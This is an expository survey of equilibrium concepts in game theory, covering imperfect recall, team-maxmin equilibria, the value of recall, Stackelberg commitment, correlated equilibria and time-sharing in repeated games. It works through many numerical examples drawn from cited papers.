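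Wichardt (2008), in *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall*, gave a simple zero-sum example of this failure. As Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček (2016), in *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games*, describe it, player 1 chooses between a and b, forgets the choice, and then chooses between c and d. Player 2 acts without knowing which combination player 1 chose. Player 1 would like to mix evenly between a followed by c and b followed by d. Player 1 can do this with a single random draw before play, but a separate draw for each choice also produces the two unwanted combinations. Piccione and Rubinstein note that Isbell and Kuhn had already shown that equilibria can fail to exist for this reason.

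*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turns Wichardt's game into a penalty shoot-out. The shooter chooses a side before the whistle, forgets that choice, and chooses again just before the kick. The shot can succeed only if the two choices match. The goalkeeper then tries to guess the side. As in matching pennies, neither player can favour a side in equilibrium. But if both choose each side with equal probability, the shooter would do better to commit to one side, because the two choices would then always match.

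These games don't contradict Nash's theorem, which guarantees an equilibrium in mixed strategies. In the guessing game's mixed equilibrium, player 1 tosses one coin before play, player 2 guesses at random, and player 1 wins half the time. Tewolde and colleagues exclude mixed strategies because carrying the result of one draw through the whole game is a form of memory.

Čermák and colleagues show exactly when an equilibrium in behavioural strategies exists in two-player games without absentmindedness where players lose information only by forgetting their own actions. One exists if and only if the same game with perfect recall has an equilibrium that prescribes the same behaviour at all the points a forgetful player would confuse. The guessing game does not meet this condition. A player 1 who remembers the first pick should choose it with a fair coin and then repeat it, playing L after L and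 R after R, but a forgetful player 1 cannot tell these two situations apart.

A game with no equilibrium has no best equilibrium to compare with pure play. One alternative is to look at what a player can guarantee, as Bošanský and colleagues do for zero-sum games. In the guessing game, a player 1 who draws separately can guarantee 1/4. Another alternative is to weaken the definition of equilibrium. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, divide a forgetful player into several selves who decide independently, extending the approach that keeps the driver's plan stable. They prove that every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind.

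### A forgetful player as a team

A forgetful player's selves share a payoff but not their knowledge, much like teammates, so results about teams also apply to forgetful players. Bridge partners, for example, share a result but cannot freely tell each other which cards they hold. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, treat teams and forgetful players as equivalent when players always know how many moves have been made, which excludes absentmindedness. A mixed strategy corresponds to a team that coordinates before play, and a behavioural strategy to a team whose members draw their actions independently. Perfect recall corresponds to teammates who can also talk during play.

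In the guessing game, two teammates each pick L or R without seeing the other's pick. They win half the time if they can first toss a shared coin that the opponent cannot see, and a quarter of the time if each tosses their own.

The team version does have an equilibrium with independent draws, because each member can change only their own pick. Suppose both members and the opponent toss fair coins. Whatever one member picks, the other matches it half the time and the opponent guesses it half the time, so the team wins with probability 1/4. A forgetful player 1 would deviate by fixing both picks at once.

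The team's best equilibrium needs randomising. In every pure equilibrium the team gets 0, because if it got more, the opponent would change the guess. In one such equilibrium, both members pick L and the opponent guesses L. If only one member switches to R, the picks disagree and the team still gets 0.

In a team-maxmin equilibrium, team members randomise independently, choosing their probabilities to maximise the team's payoff against the opponent's most damaging response. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) credits Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller with the 1997 result that no Nash equilibrium gives the team more.

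### How much a team loses without coordination

Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016), in *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, measure the loss with the price of uncorrelation: what the team can guarantee with coordinated draws, divided by what it can guarantee with independent ones. They scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. If there are n players including the opponent, and each has m actions, this ratio is at most

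m^(n−2).

To prove this, they start from the team's best coordinated plan and build an independent strategy for each member:

1. One member chooses each action as often as in the coordinated plan.
2. Every other member chooses with equal probability among the actions they sometimes use in that plan.

If the coordinated plan uses a combination of actions with probability q, the first member now chooses their part of it with probability at least q, and each of the other n − 2 members chooses theirs with probability at least 1/m. The team therefore plays the combination with probability at least q/m^(n−2). Because no payoff is negative, the team keeps at least 1/m^(n−2) of its original payoff, whatever the opponent does.

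The bound is exact. Suppose a team of n − 1 members wins 1 only if all of them and the opponent choose the same one of m actions. The team wins with probability 1/m if its members share a draw, but only 1/m^(n−1) if they draw independently, because each member must then match the opponent separately. For two members with two actions each, these probabilities are 1/2 and 1/4, as in the guessing game. For four members with three actions each, they are 1/3 and 1/81.

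If a coordinated team of k members can guarantee v, drawing independently lowers that guarantee by at most v(1 − 1/m^(k−1)). This bound is 1/4 in the guessing game. *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games* (2023) reports a bound of this form by Schulman and Vazirani for games between two teams, where m is the geometric mean of the members' numbers of strategies.

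Typical losses are much smaller. Basilico and colleagues generated 100 random games for each size they tested, with up to four team members and one opponent. In three-player games with many actions, the average ratio was about 1.15, although the worst-case ratio with 100 actions is 100. In one class of games, based on price competition between firms, coordination seemed to matter more as the number of actions grew.

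*Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2017) extends the comparison to game trees, where teammates may also be able to talk during play. In a tree with N end points, a team that can coordinate beforehand may get N/4 times as much as one that cannot. The guessing game has eight end points and a ratio of 2, and each additional team member with two actions doubles both numbers.

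Talking during play can help a team even more. Suppose the opponent picks one of m numbers, one teammate sees it, and another has to match it. The team always wins if the teammates can talk after the number is seen, but wins with probability 1/m if they can only agree on a plan beforehand. A player who sees the number but forgets it before using it is in the same position as teammates who can only plan beforehand. Celli and Gatti also found that these losses were very small on average in random trees. With perfect information there is no such loss, because the team can guarantee just as much with a deterministic plan.

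### What is memory worth?

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde et al., 2024) defines the value of recall as a player's payoff with perfect recall divided by their payoff without it. Both payoffs must come from the same kind of equilibrium, such as the best Nash equilibrium for that player.

Giving a player perfect recall means splitting an information set only where the player once knew something that distinguishes its points. This restores forgotten information without adding any new information. In one example, a lone player can get at most 2/3 while forgetful, 3/2 with perfect recall, and 2 if they also see the result of a chance move. The value of recall is therefore 3/2 divided by 2/3, which is 9/4. The further increase to 2 comes from better information.

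A driver who can count exits gets 4 instead of 4/3, so the value of recall, the ratio of these payoffs, is 3. If the motel is worth 0, the ratio is 4.

Berker and colleagues show that forgetting can lower the payoff of a lone player who plays optimally only if the game has absentmindedness or chance moves. Without them, the player can plan the whole route to the best end point in advance and doesn't need to remember anything on the way.

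Their bound for absentmindedness depends on how often a path repeats an information set. Suppose the path to the best end point passes one information set n times and takes action a on n_a of those occasions. The player can choose each action a with probability n_a/n every time. The probability of staying on the path is then

α = the product of (n_a/n)^(n_a) over all the actions taken there.

If the path repeats several information sets, α is the product of these figures. In a game without chance moves, the value of recall is at most 1/α. The driver gets home by taking each of two actions once, so α is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 and the bound is 4. The value of recall equals 4 exactly when the motel is worth 0.

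Forgetting can greatly reduce a player's chance of success. Suppose a player has to choose L in five successive rounds and then R in the next five. A player with perfect recall can count the rounds and always succeed. A player who never knows which round it is can do no better than toss a fair coin each time, which succeeds with probability 1 in 1,024.

Chance moves cause a loss when a player sees a result and later forgets it. In another example from Berker and colleagues, chance selects one of n actions with equal probability, and the player wins 1 by copying it twice. The player sees the selected action before the first copy but has forgotten it by the second. A player with perfect recall always wins, while a forgetful player wins with probability 1/n, so the value of recall is n. Randomising doesn't help because every guess is equally likely to be right.

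If a game has chance moves but no absentmindedness, forgetting divides the player's best payoff by at most β, the largest number of end points that can still occur once all the player's choices are fixed. With perfect recall, the best payoff is the sum of payoff times probability over at most β end points, so at least one end point contributes 1/β of the total or more. A forgetful player can aim for that end point alone and get at least that much. If a game has both chance moves and absentmindedness, Berker and colleagues prove that the two bounds multiply, so the value of recall is at most β/α, using the largest β and the smallest α in the tree.

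They also point out that the price of uncorrelation is a special case of the value of recall, if we treat the team as one forgetful player.

### When better memory hurts both players

A lone player can always ignore what they remember, so a better memory cannot reduce their best payoff. With other players this is no longer true, because they may respond to it. Berker and colleagues give an example in which Alice has a small amount of money, ε, and can either walk away with it or try an investment bot called Bobble. If she tries the bot, it first goes through a free trial:

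- If Bobble cheats during the trial, Alice ends up with 2ε and Bobble gets 0.
- If Bobble cooperates in the trial and cheats afterwards, Alice gets 0 and Bobble gets 3.
- If Bobble cooperates both times, Alice gets 1 and Bobble gets 2.

Suppose Bobble cannot tell whether the trial is over. It then has to cooperate with the same probability p at both points, and if Alice tries it, its expected payoff is

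2p² + 3p(1 − p) = 3p − p².

This increases up to p = 1, so Bobble always cooperates. Cheating more often after the trial would also mean cheating more often during it, when Bobble gets nothing. Alice therefore trusts the bot, and the total is 3.

If Bobble had perfect recall, it would cooperate during the trial and cheat afterwards. Alice would expect this and walk away with ε, leaving Bobble with 0. For ε = 0.1, better memory reduces the total payoff from 3 to 0.1, and both players are worse off. Neither outcome involves randomising. Bobble would do better to give up its memory, as long as Alice knew it had.

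## What do advance commitment and shared random signals change?

In equilibrium, a player randomises only between actions that are equally good for that player. Players who can commit in advance can also randomise between actions that aren't equally good for them. If all the players can see the same coin flip, they don't have to randomise themselves, because they can choose their actions based on the result.

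### Committing to a coin flip

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, publicly commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, plays a best response to it. The leader chooses the strategy that gives it the highest payoff, given the follower's response. The idea comes from Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 model of a market in which one firm announces how much it will produce before its rival decides. *Computing Stackelberg Equilibrium with Memory in Sequential Games* (Aradhye, Bošanský and Hlaváček, 2021) follows the usual convention that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and shows that the follower then never needs to randomise, though the leader may need to. When the leader randomises, the follower knows the probabilities but not the outcomes of later draws.

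In the commitment game, the follower moves first and either stays out, which gives the leader 0 and the follower 1, or enters. After entry, the leader picks (M, 0) or (0, 2), where M is above 1 and the leader's payoff comes first. Aradhye and colleagues use this game with M = 2. Without commitment, the leader would pick (M, 0), so the follower stays out. The leader can do better only by committing to a random choice:

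| Leader commits to | Follower's payoff from entering | Follower's choice | Leader's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (M, 0) | 0 | Stays out | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | Enters | 0 | 2 |
| Each with probability 1/2 | 1 | Enters (indifferent) | M/2 | 1 + M/2 |

The limit is 1/2, as in the entry game, because the follower would stay out if (M, 0) were any more likely. A leader who doesn't want to rely on a tie can choose 0.49 and earn almost as much.

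The best total is the same as in the entry game, where the judge can randomise because the judge has no stake in the case. The leader here does have a stake and, once the follower has entered, would rather pick (M, 0) for certain. In equilibrium, therefore, the leader flips a coin after entry only if a binding promise requires it.

Randomising can help even in a tree without ties. Suppose we replace (0, 2) with (1, 2), so that neither player gets the same payoff at two end points. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium is still for the follower to stay out. A pure commitment now earns the leader at most 1, while committing to a fair coin flip earns (M + 1)/2. Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer (2014), in *On the value of commitment*, call the ratio of these two payoffs the mixed versus pure commitment ratio. In this game it grows without limit as M rises.

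Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues (2015), in *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games*, show which end points a leader can reach with a pure commitment when there are two players, perfect information and no chance moves. At each of the follower's decisions along the path, the follower must expect at least as much from the end point as from leaving the path and being punished as harshly as the leader can. In the commitment game, (M, 0) fails this test because the follower gets 1 by staying out. The even mix of (M, 0) and (0, 2) gives the follower 1 on average, so it passes.

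The follower also needs a reason to believe the probabilities. If the leader picks (M, 0) in a single play, the follower cannot tell whether the leader flipped a coin. This matters less when the leader acts repeatedly. Bošanský and colleagues mention protecting ports and airports, where an attacker can watch how often the police patrol each place before choosing a target.

### When commitment makes randomising unnecessary

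In the five-move game, if player 2 can commit to passing at moves 2 and 4, player 1 takes (2, H) at once and nobody has to randomise. Here commitment replaces a random threat with a certain one. In the commitment game, the leader still needs the coin flip, because no single end point gives the follower enough and the leader more than 0.

Commitment can also lower the players' total payoff, because the leader cares only about their own. Suppose the follower can either take (2, 1), with the leader's payoff listed first, or let the leader choose between (1, 10) and (0, 0). Without commitment, the follower lets the leader choose, the leader picks (1, 10), and the total is 11. If the leader commits to (0, 0), the follower takes (2, 1) instead, which raises the leader's payoff to 2 but lowers the total to 3.

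### Adding signals to a commitment

A leader may gain more by sending the follower signals during play. In an example from Bošanský and colleagues, the follower can first leave with 2 or go on. A follower who goes on turns left or right, and then the leader makes the last move:

- After left, the leader can mix two actions equally, which gives the leader 2 and the follower 1 on average.
- After right, the leader can choose (1, 3) or hold the follower to 1.

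The leader wants the follower to turn left, but a follower who expects only 1 from turning left will leave and take 2. The leader's best behavioural strategy is to promise (1, 3) after right and threaten a worse result after left. The follower then goes on and turns right, and the leader earns 1.

With signals, the leader earns 1.5. Once the follower has gone on, the leader sends one of two signals with equal probability:

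- If the signal is "left", the leader will mix equally after left and hold the follower to 1 after right.
- If the signal is "right", the leader will choose (1, 3) after right and punish the follower after left.

The follower cannot gain by disobeying either signal. The leader expects 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 1 = 1.5, and the follower expects 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 3 = 2, which is just enough to make continuing worthwhile.

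The signals work because they change the leader's plan and the follower's reply together. With separate random draws, the leader could not limit its generosity after right to the times when the follower was going to turn right. The signal also has to come after the follower has chosen to go on, because a follower who knew beforehand that it would be "left" would expect a payoff of 1 and leave.

The leader can sometimes use moves in the game as the signal. Aradhye and colleagues study games on graphs, where several routes can lead to the same position. If both players remember the route, the leader can choose it at random and use it to tell the follower what to do next. In one of their examples, the leader earns strictly more this way than with any strategy that ignores the route.

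### A coin before play

Players can also use random signals when nobody can commit. A public coin is a random draw that every player sees and that does not affect the payoffs. If the players see it before the first move, they can play one equilibrium after heads and another after tails. The game that follows is the same in both cases, so their strategies after each result must form an equilibrium of the original game. Their expected payoffs are an average of equilibrium payoffs, so their expected total cannot exceed the best equilibrium's expected total.

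A coin before play can still help whoever would otherwise be worst off. Suppose two players choose at the same time, with these payoffs:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | (0, 0) | (2, 7) |
| **Bottom** | (7, 2) | (0, 0) |

This game is a version of the battle of the sexes. It has two pure equilibria, with payoffs (2, 7) and (7, 2), and one where both players randomise and each expects only 14/9, because they often fail to coordinate. In every equilibrium, at least one player expects 2 or less. If a fair coin decides which pure equilibrium to play, each player expects 4.5, and the total is 9, as in either pure equilibrium.

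Two players can produce such a coin by themselves. Each tosses a coin, and they announce the results at the same time. They play one equilibrium if the results match and the other if they differ. As long as one of them tosses a fair coin and reports it honestly, the other cannot change the odds. Forges, in *Correlated Equilibria and Communication in Games*, notes that two players who can only talk before play can only reach averages of Nash equilibria, because they both know everything that was said. To do better, they need signals that only one of them sees.

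### Private advice

In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, a mediator draws a combination of pure strategies from probabilities that everyone knows, and tells each player only their own part. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey. In symbols, let p(a, s) be the probability that the mediator advises a player to choose a and the others to choose s, and let u be that player's payoff. For every a and every alternative b,

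the sum over all s of p(a, s) × [u(a, s) − u(b, s)] must be at least 0.

If the mediator draws each player's advice independently, these are the conditions for a Nash equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, the draws can also depend on one another, so the mediator can recommend some combinations of actions without the worse ones that independent draws would also produce.

Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, retell an example of Aumann's in which this raises both players' payoffs above those in any Nash equilibrium:

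| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | (6, 6) | (0, 0) | (2, 7) |
| **Middle** | (0, 0) | (4, 4) | (3, 0) |
| **Bottom** | (7, 2) | (0, 3) | (0, 0) |

The game has three Nash equilibria. The pure one gives each player 4, and the two random ones give each player 14/3 and 56/23. The best total is therefore 28/3, or about 9.3. Now let a mediator pick (Top, Left), (Top, Right) or (Bottom, Left) with probability 1/3 each. Player 1 has no reason to disobey:

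- If the advice is Bottom, player 2 must have been told Left, and Bottom gives player 1 the highest payoff, 7.
- If the advice is Top, player 2 is equally likely to choose Left or Right. Top is then worth 4 on average, compared with 1.5 for Middle and 3.5 for Bottom.

The game is symmetric, so the same holds for player 2. Each player expects (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5, for a total of 10.

Changing the probabilities raises the total a little further. Player 1 will obey an instruction to play Top only if (Top, Left) is at most twice as likely as (Top, Right), since switching to Bottom gains 1 if player 2 plays Left and loses 2 if player 2 plays Right. Similarly, player 2 will obey an instruction to play Left only if (Top, Left) is at most twice as likely as (Bottom, Left). So (Top, Left) can have a probability of at most 1/2, with 1/4 each for (Top, Right) and (Bottom, Left). This gives a total of 10.5,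 the highest in any correlated equilibrium of the game.

The advice has to be private. If player 1 knew that the mediator had picked (Top, Left), player 1 would switch to Bottom and get 7 instead of 6. The advice also means that the players don't need to randomise. When the three combinations are equally likely, each player strictly prefers to follow the advice rather than being indifferent between actions. In Aumann's original definition, a correlated equilibrium is a pure Nash equilibrium of a larger game that includes the signals.

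In two-player zero-sum games, a mediator cannot improve either player's payoff, because each player can ignore the advice and still guarantee the value of the game. Laboratory evidence suggests that people respond to a mediator when it is in their interest. Forges and Ray report that in a 2010 experiment by Duffy and Feltovich, which used a game similar to the corners of Aumann's, subjects followed about 75% of recommendations that formed a correlated equilibrium and 53% of those that did not.

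In a two-player game, a leader who can commit to a randomised strategy does at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium, as von Stengel and Zamir show for games with simultaneous moves. In a correlated equilibrium, each piece of advice to the follower is a best response to the probabilities of the leader's actions given that advice. The leader's payoff is an average over these pieces of advice, so at least one gives the leader the average or more, and the leader can commit to the action probabilities given that advice.

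In Aumann's game, player 1 can commit to playing Top and Bottom with probability 1/2 each. Left is then player 2's best reply, and player 1 earns 6.5. By committing to a pure strategy, player 1 can earn at most 4, from Middle. Von Stengel and Zamir find that most of their conclusions for two-player games no longer hold with three or more players.

### When the players learn the result

A coin can do more if the players see it during play. In the entry game, suppose that everyone sees a fair coin after player 1 enters and before player 2 moves. Player 2 chooses a after heads and b after tails. Both players act deterministically, but player 1 faces the same odds as in the best randomised equilibrium, so player 1 enters and the expected total is again 1 + M/2. For M = 10, the best totals without random choices by the players are:

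| When player 1 sees the coin | Best total |
|---|---|
| There is no coin | 2 |
| Before choosing In or Out | 2 |
| After choosing In | 6 |

If player 1 sees the result of the coin toss before choosing, the coin only selects between the two pure equilibria. The toss could still take place before play, as long as player 1 did not learn the result before choosing. A mediator could show the result to player 2 alone.

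Player 2's payoff still doesn't depend on the choice, so player 2 gains nothing by following the coin. But the public coin makes the choice easier to check. If it lands on heads and player 2 chooses b, everyone can see that player 2 ignored it. When player 2 flips a coin in private, nobody can tell from one round whether player 2 used the right probabilities.

The same replacement works in any finite tree with perfect information. Before each random choice, the players see a public draw with the same probabilities, and the mover follows it. Nobody's incentives change, because the mover is indifferent between the actions in the mix and the other players would have seen the chosen action right afterwards anyway. When moves are hidden, a public draw can reveal a choice that the player needs to keep secret. In the H-T-S game, for example, a player would lose the prize every time if everyone could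 see their coin.

In the five-move game, a public draw also removes the need for player 2 to be indifferent. Suppose that if player 1 passes at move 3, the players see a card that is red with probability 1/3 and blue otherwise. After red, player 1 would pick (0, 1) at the end, so player 2 takes (4, 2) at move 4. After blue, player 1 would pick (0, 3), so player 2 passes. The earlier choices follow:

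- At move 3, passing is worth 1/3 × 4 = 4/3 to player 1, more than the 1 from stopping.
- At move 2, passing is worth 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 3 = 8/3 to player 2, more than the 1 from stopping.
- At move 1, passing is worth 4/3 to player 1, who therefore takes (2, H).

Nobody ever draws the card, because the game ends at the first move. Only the prospect of the draw matters.

### A coin that no advice before play can replace

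Forges and Ray give an example in which even private advice before play cannot replace a coin toss during play. Player 1 can end the game with 3 for each player, or enter the battle of the sexes described above. Entering and then playing Top gives player 1 at most 2, so player 1 would never follow advice to do this. Player 1 will therefore play Bottom after entering, so player 2 gets at most 2 if player 1 enters and 3 otherwise. But if a fair coin tossed between the two stages decides which pure equilibrium to play, both players expect 4.5 when player 1 enters. If the coin selects (2, 7), player 1 learns this only after entering and can no longer leave with 3.

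The best total in this game is 9 with or without the coin, because player 1 can enter and get (7, 2). The coin would also raise the total if player 2 could end the game after player 1 enters, with 3 for each. Without a coin, one of the players would expect less than 3 in every equilibrium of the battle and would leave, so the best total would be 6, even if the players could randomise. With a coin toss after both have stayed, each would expect 4.5, so both would stay and the total would be 9.

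Advice before play doesn't help here either. Player 1 would follow advice to stay and play Top only if player 2 were certain to leave, and player 2 gets at most 2 if player 1 plays Bottom. The players can share the risk of getting just 2 only if, when they decide whether to stay, neither knows who will get it.

### Advice that arrives move by move

*Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (von Stengel and Forges, 2008) adapts correlated equilibrium to game trees. The mediator still draws a complete pure strategy for every player before play, but reveals each recommended move only when the player reaches the information set where it applies. A player who disobeys receives no further advice (Farina, Ling and colleagues, *Correlation in Extensive-Form Games*, 2019). Anyone considering a deviation must therefore consider how well they could do without advice for the rest of the game.

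Delaying the advice can also keep a player from misusing information meant for another situation. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, describe a job application game of von Stengel and Forges. The applicant is strong or weak with equal probability and knows which. The applicant sends an eager or a generic letter, and the company, which sees only the letter, accepts or rejects. The letter itself has no effect on the payoffs, which are, with the applicant's first:

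| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong applicant** | (4, 10) | (0, 6) |
| **Weak applicant** | (6, 0) | (0, 6) |

Accepting everyone gives the company an average of 5, and rejecting everyone gives it 6. A letter cannot distinguish the applicants, because a weak applicant would copy any letter that got a strong one accepted. In every Nash equilibrium, and in every correlated equilibrium with advice before play, the company rejects everyone and the total payoff is 6.

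With advice at each move, the mediator can choose one of the letters at random as a password:

1. A strong applicant learns the password and sends that letter.
2. A weak applicant gets advice to send one of the two letters, chosen by a separate coin flip.
3. When the letter arrives, the mediator advises the company to accept it if it is the password and reject it otherwise.

A strong applicant who obeys always gets the job. A weak applicant has no clue to the password, so either letter succeeds half the time and has an expected payoff of 3. If the advice is to accept, the applicant is strong with probability (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3, and accepting gives the company an expected 20/3, which is more than 6. If the advice is to reject, the applicant must be weak. Both types of applicant and the company therefore follow the advice. The applicant expects 3.5 and the company 6.5, for a total of 10,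 which is the highest possible even if the company can see who is strong.

If the applicant received the whole plan before learning their own type, a weak applicant would know which letter a strong one was supposed to send, and would send it too. The scheme also depends on the mediator knowing which information set the player has reached. If the mediator had to ask, a weak applicant could claim to be strong and learn the strong applicant's letter. In a communication equilibrium, where players report what they know to the mediator, honest reporting must therefore also be a best response. Forges and Ray remark that the extensive-form concept has useful mathematical properties but still lacks firm foundations.

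### How the concepts fit together

Each kind of equilibrium in the table includes all the outcomes of those above it, so the best total never falls from one row to the next. Cheval and colleagues set out this order for every row except the public coin, whose place follows from the averaging argument.

| Equilibrium | What the players learn | When they can refuse to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | Nothing | – |
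| Nash with a public coin before play | The result of the coin | After seeing it |
| Correlated | Their own whole plan, before play | After seeing it |
| Extensive-form correlated | Their own next move, when they reach it | After seeing it |
| Extensive-form coarse correlated | Their own next move, when they reach it | Before seeing each recommendation |
| Coarse correlated | Their own whole plan | Only before play, without seeing any of it |

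In Aumann's game, the best total rises from 28/3 to 10.5 when the advice becomes private. In the job application game, it rises from 6 to 10 when the advice arrives move by move. Every extensive-form correlated equilibrium is also an agent-form correlated equilibrium, a variant in which a player can disobey at only one information set and must then follow the advice again.

The coarse versions combine signals with commitment, because a player who accepts the advice must follow it. Forges and Ray give an example from Moulin and Vial:

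| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | (3, 3) | (1, 1) | (4, 1) |
| **Middle** | (1, 4) | (7, 2) | (0, 0) |
| **Bottom** | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, 7) |

The only correlated equilibrium is (Top, Left), with a total payoff of 6. Suppose a mediator will pick (Top, Left), (Middle, Centre) or (Bottom, Right) with probability 1/3 each. Before the draw, each player decides whether to let the mediator choose their move. If both do, each expects (3 + 7 + 2)/3 = 4. If only one does, the other can expect at most (3 + 1 + 4)/3 = 8/3. Both therefore agree, and the expected total is 8. If they could back out after seeing their advice, player 2 would respond to Middle by playing Left, to get 4 instead of 2, and player 1 would respond to Right by playing Top.

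## Does long or repeated play replace randomisation?

Players who meet many times can often alternate between actions instead of tossing a coin. In the entry game, the coin flip matters because it gives player 1 an average payoff of 1, between the 0 from a and the 2 from b. If the same players repeat the game, player 2 can get the same average without chance by choosing a in some rounds and b in others. Game theorists call this time-sharing.

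### Taking turns

In the entry game, two rounds are enough to replace the coin flip. Suppose player 2 chooses a in the first round, then b in the second if player 1 entered the first time and a otherwise. Player 1 gets 0 + 2 = 2 by entering twice and 1 + 1 = 2 by staying out twice, so player 1 is willing to enter. With M = 10, the total is 10 + 2 = 12, or 6 per round, the same as with the coin flip. Player 2's plan is credible because player 2 gets 0 whatever happens.

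The order matters because player 1 accepts the bad round only for the reward that follows it. If player 2 chose b first and a second, player 1 would enter for 2 and then stay out for 1, and the two rounds would bring only 3.

If play never ends and the players care about long-run averages, player 2 can alternate and threaten to choose a forever if player 1 ever stays out. Player 1 then averages 1 whether or not they ever stay out. Without the threat, player 1 would stay out whenever player 2 was due to choose a, and would average 1.5.

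Repetition can also replace the random threat in the five-move game. Suppose H = 10 and player 1 takes (2, 10) at once in every round. If player 1 ever passes, player 2 passes too, player 1 takes (1, 0) at move 3, and the next round starts afresh. Player 2 gives up a payoff of 1 in that round by passing instead of taking (3, 1). But if player 2 takes (3, 1), the players can switch permanently to the pure equilibrium that ends there, which gives player 2 a payoff of 1 per round instead of 10. The threat to pass is therefore credible without randomising.

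### Velner's theorem

Velner (2012), in *The Complexity of Infinitely Repeated Alternating Move Games*, proves that pure strategies are enough in a class of endless games. The players take turns in a fixed order, and on each turn one player may change their action. Everyone then receives a payoff that depends on all the players' latest actions. Each player wants the highest long-run average payoff. Velner's example is five telecommunication companies that see each other's prices and can update their own.

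For every Nash equilibrium of such a game, there is a pure one that gives each player at least as much, so the best equilibrium never needs randomising. The proof builds the pure equilibrium as follows:

1. Treat the game as a map. A position consists of everyone's latest action and whose turn it is. There are finitely many positions, and because players can always go back to an earlier action, play can get from any position to any other.
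2. Find each player's punishment value. When all the others unite against one player, the result is a two-player zero-sum game. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski proved in 1979 that both sides of such a game have optimal deterministic strategies, so pure punishments are as harsh as random ones.
3. Note that any endless path that gives every player at least their punishment value is the outcome of a pure equilibrium. The players follow the path, and if one of them leaves it, the others punish that player forever.
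4. Turn the random strategies into a loop. Choose a number of rounds large enough that the expected averages are close to their long-run levels. The strategies can produce only finitely many sequences of that length. Put these sequences end to end, repeating each in proportion to its probability. The moves that connect them are few by comparison, so the averages along the loop are close to the expected ones.
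5. Build more accurate loops in the same way, and play each one many times before going on to the next. In the long run, every player averages at least as much as in the random equilibrium. That equilibrium gave them at least their punishment value, so step 3 applies.

Step 4 is a general form of time-sharing, and it works only because no move is final. If player 2's first choice between a and b also fixed the result of every later round of the entry game, time-sharing would be impossible, and the endless game would need a coin flip just as the single one does. This is why the theorem does not conflict with the three-player game on a graph whose best equilibrium for one player is randomised.

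Velner's punishments may not be credible, because carrying them out could hurt the punishers forever. When payoffs are long-run averages, the players can instead punish each deviation just long enough to remove almost all of the average gain from it, then return to the equilibrium path. A finite number of bad rounds doesn't lower anyone's long-run average.

### Impatient players

In most economic models, players care less about later rounds. With a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, a payoff in the next round counts δ times as much as the same payoff now. Multiplying the discounted sum by 1 − δ is convenient because a payoff of 1 in every round is then worth 1.

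Strict alternation now fails in the entry game. When a is due, player 1 expects 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on, which is worth 2δ/(1 + δ), less than the 1 from staying out. A slightly different schedule solves the problem. Let v be the value to player 1 of the remaining schedule, which must be at least 1 at the start of every round. If player 2 chooses a now, the later rounds must be worth v/δ. If player 2 chooses b, they must be worth

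(v − 2(1 − δ))/δ.

The value owed to player 1 starts at v = 1. Player 2 chooses b whenever this leaves at least 1 owed for the later rounds, and a otherwise. If δ is at least 2/3, the value owed never exceeds 2, the most that player 1 can get, so player 1 gets exactly 1 and the total is exactly 6, as with the coin. For δ = 0.9, the schedule alternates for twelve rounds, starting with a, and the b in round twelve is followed by another b.

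If δ is below 1/2, player 1 never enters when a is certain, because even b in every later round would be worth only 2δ, less than 1. The best pure total falls back to 2, while a coin flip in every round still gives 6. The players need much less patience in the repeated five-move game. Player 2 gets 0 now and 10 per round later, worth 10δ, by carrying out the threat, compared with 1 in every round by taking (3, 1). The threat is therefore credible if δ is at least 0.1.

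### Hidden moves and harsh punishments

Taking turns can work even when the players choose at the same time. In the H-T-S game with M = 10, both players can choose H in odd rounds, so that player 1 wins the prize, while player 2 chooses T in even rounds and wins. The player due to lose could switch and win 10 immediately, but both would then choose S forever and get 1 each. This deters switching if

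10δ/(1 + δ) ≥ 10(1 − δ) + δ,

that is, if δ is at least 2/3. The total is 10 per round, as in the randomised equilibrium of the single game, and the players need neither coins nor secrecy.

Randomising can still matter for punishments. Suppose two players repeat this game, choosing at the same time and seeing each other's actions afterwards:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
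| **Middle** | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |
| **Bottom** | (1/2, 9) | (1/2, 9) | (1/2, 10) |

The highest total is 10.5, at (Bottom, Right), but player 1 gets only 1/2 there and would get 1 by switching to Middle. No pure action by player 2 can hold player 1 below 1, because player 1 can get 1 by playing Top against Left and at least 1 by playing Middle against Centre or Right. In a pure equilibrium, player 1 can predict each action and reply to it, so player 1 must average at least 1. The best pure equilibrium therefore has the players choose (Bottom, Right) in four rounds out of five and (Middle, Centre) in the fifth, for an average total of 9.

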